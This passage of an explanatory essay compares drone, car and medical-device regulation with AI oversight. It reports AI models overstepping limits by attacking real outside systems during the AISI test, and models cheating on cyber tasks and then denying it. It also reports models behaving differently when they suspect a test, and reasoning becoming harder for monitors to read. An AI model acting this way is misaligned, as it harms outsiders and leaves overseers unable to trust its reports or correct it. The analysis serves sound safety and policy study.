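Engineers can catch some of the failures that tests miss by putting a conventional program around a neural network to check its output and take over when the output breaks a fixed limit. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a literature review that found no single method sufficient at every level of criticality. This kind of monitoring, mathematical proof and restrictions on the system's architecture each met only some of the certification objectives.

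A checking program can reject a command to dive below a minimum height, but it can miss a failure in detect and avoid. If a camera misses a helicopter, its output looks like a normal empty sky, so the checking program would need its own way to detect the helicopter, such as a radio receiver.

These practices do not yet form a settled method. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) describes a research project that ended in September 2024 and still reported uncertainty about how to certify learned software with confidence.

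### Self-driving cars

American car makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) mostly steps in afterwards. States decide where driverless cars may operate. California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and commercial service, so companies there gain permission for wider operations in stages, as Zipline did.

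In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Since an amendment in 2025, they have had five days to report the most serious crashes, such as fatal ones. NHTSA publishes these reports, which makes the system more open than the FAA's collection of drone anomaly reports. But the order does not require companies to report how many miles they drive, so outsiders can calculate a company's crash rate only if it publishes its mileage.

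In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) as it pulled over to the side of the road. Pulling over was the automatic fallback after a collision, and the software had misjudged the type of collision. As with the M2, a safety measure caused harm.

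Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA on time, as the agency's order required, but its first reports left out the most important fact, that the car had dragged a pedestrian. In 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. A regulator that relies on a company's written account also needs the video and the vehicle's logs.

Cars do have one advantage over drones in testing, because they cover great distances. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. This would take 12.5 years with 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, or five months with 3,000 cars. A large fleet can therefore produce strong evidence quickly, but only after many cars are already on public roads.

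### Medical software and changes agreed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has the most developed process for handling changes to a product. A 2022 law allows manufacturers to include a "predetermined change control plan" when they submit a device for review. In its 2024 guidance for AI devices, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

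For a hypothetical program that flags bleeding on brain scans, the plan might allow the company to retrain it on images from new scanners. The protocol could require each new version to find at least 95% of the bleeds in a set of 500 scans that the developers have never used for training, and to do no worse on any one make of scanner. Hospitals would not receive a version that failed. Looking for tumours as well would be a new use and would need a new application.

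The FAA's arrangement for the M2 was less flexible, since Matternet had to wait 27 days for a decision on a single change. Under the FDA's approach, the agency reviews the test once, in advance, and the company can then use it repeatedly.

For that to work, the product needs a narrow purpose and a measure for judging whether a new version is worse. The plan should also limit the number of attempts or require new scans after a few of them, because an inferior version can pass by luck. If each inferior version has a 5% chance of passing and the company tries 20 of them on the same 500 scans, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%, assuming the results are independent.

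Drone companies could use similar plans for detection software, with recorded encounters in place of scans. Such a plan could still miss a problem like the one in the May 2019 crash. Matternet based its sensor setting on test flights, so the setting would probably have passed any test built from those flights.

### General-purpose AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The same model may book travel for one customer and rewrite accounting software for another, so its developer cannot list its uses in advance the way Matternet listed its drone routes.

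Companies that deploy AI agents can often state in advance what an agent will do and enforce those limits. A clinic that uses an agent to arrange appointments can state that it will only read the calendar and send messages to registered patients, and can enforce this by giving it no password to anything else. This suggests that regulators could approve particular deployments as well as the model, just as FOCA, the Swiss aviation regulator, approved flights over Zurich as well as assessing the drone.

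An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows the risk of relying on an instruction instead of an enforced boundary. In July 2026, its staff asked Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. They had switched on internet access, as was standard for such tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

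AISI responded much as FOCA and Swiss Post had after the second Zurich crash. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and set three conditions for restarting them: tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring and a review of how it designs the tests. It resumed most testing around the start of October.

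The investigation was less like the Swiss one, because AISI examined the incident in its own tests and Anthropic examined its own model. Both published unflattering findings about their own work. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Still, a separate board would have been better placed to ask whether AISI should have allowed internet access.

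### Safety cases for AI models

Researchers have begun to write safety cases for AI models. Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possible arguments into four kinds:

- **inability:** the model cannot cause a catastrophe even if it tries;
- **control:** outside measures would stop it;
- **trustworthiness:** it would behave well even though it could do harm;
- **deference:** a credible AI adviser judges the system to be safe.

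The first three have rough counterparts in Zurich. The drone weighs 13 kilograms, too little to demolish a house. A parachute limits the harm when it fails, and a long record of safe flights shows that it rarely fails.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) presents an inability argument for hacking. It breaks the claim that a model would not add much to cyber risk into smaller claims about particular attackers, targets and methods, and supports each with tests. Drone operators' applications have a similar structure.

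The evidence for an AI system's limits is less firm than the evidence for a drone's. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI caught all five of the leading models it examined cheating on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. A high score may therefore mean that the model found a way around the task. An argument that AI models can't do something dangerous also no longer holds once a more capable model comes out, whereas a drone's weight doesn't change between certification and service.

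Once developers can no longer argue that a model is incapable of harm, they have to rely more on control. As a partial fallback, an operator can stop an agent and cancel its passwords, but this does not undo what the agent has already done, such as sending an email or deleting a file. The monitor also has to detect the problem in time.

### Reporting and audit laws in three states

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect the same day. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large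 frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of the four kinds involve actual harm:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.

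The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The Mythos 5 incident would probably not qualify, because it apparently injured nobody and the model's targets were outsiders rather than Anthropic. American accident rules have a similar gap for exempt drones, but the FAA asks delivery companies for separate reports on smaller faults. A state could similarly require developers to report each time an agent leaves its permitted environment and how many hours agents ran.

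California's reports are also confidential. Starting in 2027, the state's emergency office is due to publish a yearly summary without names, which is more than the FAA has promised for its drone anomaly reports.

The largest difference from aviation is that these laws rely on disclosure, reporting and audits rather than permission to release a model. Testing by AISI is also voluntary, whereas Matternet could not have chosen to skip FOCA's review. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to the institute, the first time the company had skipped this step, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026).

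### Limits on what a drone can do

A drone's mass, speed and location limit the harm it can do, so a regulator can work out a worst case for a route, as in SORA. No similar calculation exists for a general-purpose agent, because the harm it can do depends on what it can reach, and a single email or command can affect many people or systems.

Shared faults are a bigger problem for widely used AI models than for drones. A fault in the M2's software was present in every M2 with the same settings, but each drone could crash in only one place. If a million customers use the same AI model, a newly discovered weakness could affect all of them within hours. SORA adds up risk per flight hour and doesn't account for failures that occur in all copies at once.

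A drone also behaves the same in a test as in service, apart from differences in weather, wear and handling. The M2 could not distinguish a certification flight from a delivery. By contrast, Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised emissions tests and reduced exhaust pollution only during them, and European regulators later added emissions tests on the road. A language model can infer from the situation that it may be in a test, without anyone writing software for that purpose.

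### When a model suspects a test

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) gives the clearest evidence of this. In 96% of runs of one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

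Test results can be misleading if an agent behaves differently whenever it suspects a test. Suppose an agent goes through 300 situations that tempt it to break a rule, and never does. By the rule of three, its rate of misbehaviour is below 1% with 95% confidence. But if it suspects a test in 96% of runs, only the other 12 are evidence of how it behaves in service, and 12 clean runs are compatible with a rate as high as 22%.

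That is a worst case, because a model that considers whether it is being tested may act no differently. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared agents' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but an accurate description of what the test measured improved its results, and a wrong description made them worse.

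Other evidence points the opposite way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task measured its behaviour. Its predecessor's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls it tentative. The result is consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's view that what matters is whether the model knows what is being measured.

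In its own audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because a regulator can correct for a bias only if its size and direction are known.

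Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning claims that the people involved are simulated. Good behaviour deserves less weight if the model has recognised the test. Under this approach, a model can still fail because of its test results, but it needs other evidence to pass.

Monitoring models in service could make up for some of this, as flight data do for drones. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) describes AI oversight as a combination of audits before release, monitoring in use and investigation after incidents, which is close to the aviation pattern. But monitoring often depends on reading the reasoning that a model writes down, and models now need to write down less of it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved competition mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes,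 without written working. Earlier models that AISI tested had managed only six-minute problems. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### The argument over aviation as a model

Supporters of the aviation model first cite its numerical risk limits and safety record. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that AI regulation lacks measurable limits on risk and that aviation proves such limits are possible for very complex systems. It cites aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours and states that no commercial crash on record resulted from a failure in software certified under DO-178.

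DO-178C prescribes how thoroughly developers must work, depending on how severe a software failure would be, but it does not measure the software's failure rate. The one-in-a-billion limit on failure rates applies to the aircraft's systems. For software, the industry relies on careful process because nobody could make that measurement.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software responded to faulty sensor data by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The software did what its specification required, so the specification was at fault. Under DO-178C, the aviation software standard, developers check a program against its requirements. This helps little when the requirements are wrong, or when nobody can write them all down, as with a general-purpose agent.

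Regulators of other autonomous systems could still state the failure rate they will tolerate and require applicants to argue that their systems meet it. SORA, for example, sets a limit of one loss of control per 1,000 hours at SAIL III. The three state laws set no such limit for AI models, and leave each developer to decide how much risk is acceptable and to publish its reasoning.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) recommends aviation's thorough documentation and outside validation as a model for AI. It also gives the best reasons for caution about following that model: AI may gain capabilities nobody foresaw, it may be dangerous while still in development, and people may apply it in unpredictable ways. The Mythos 5 incident supports the second reason, since the harm to outsiders happened during a test, and approval at release would have come too late. In aviation, companies normally need permission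 for test flights too, but no American state requires permission to run a risky AI test.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes from the 737 MAX case that auditors of AI companies must be genuinely independent. Boeing had done much of the certification work itself, a practice Congress limited in 2020. Drone regulation offers mixed support for this conclusion. The STSB produced the most useful account of a drone failure because it was independent, but the FAA's proposed Part 108 would let manufacturers declare that their own drones comply. SORA also shows that independence is hard to achieve in a field with few experts.

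*Frontier AI Auditing* points out that aviation's safety record belongs to scheduled airlines in rich countries and that other kinds of flying do much worse, which supporters of the comparison often leave out. Medical drones are one of those other kinds. The M2 lost control about once in 200 hours over Switzerland, and regulators could tolerate so little proof of its safety because it was small. Applying the lighter methods of drone approval to AI agents would require something that limits harm as reliably as a drone's low weight does.

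The practical objection to certifying AI models this way is that it takes too long. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Matternet's type certificate took more than four years, and even London's single route took thirteen months from the first formal meeting to the first flight. An authority that examined every model this way would always be judging an old one. It could instead approve the limits around the model, such as its passwords, network access and monitoring, and let the developer replace the model within them. The FAA does something similar when it certifies a drone against a minimum specification for the ground equipment. But unlike a new control-room computer, each new model may be better than the last at getting past the approved limits.
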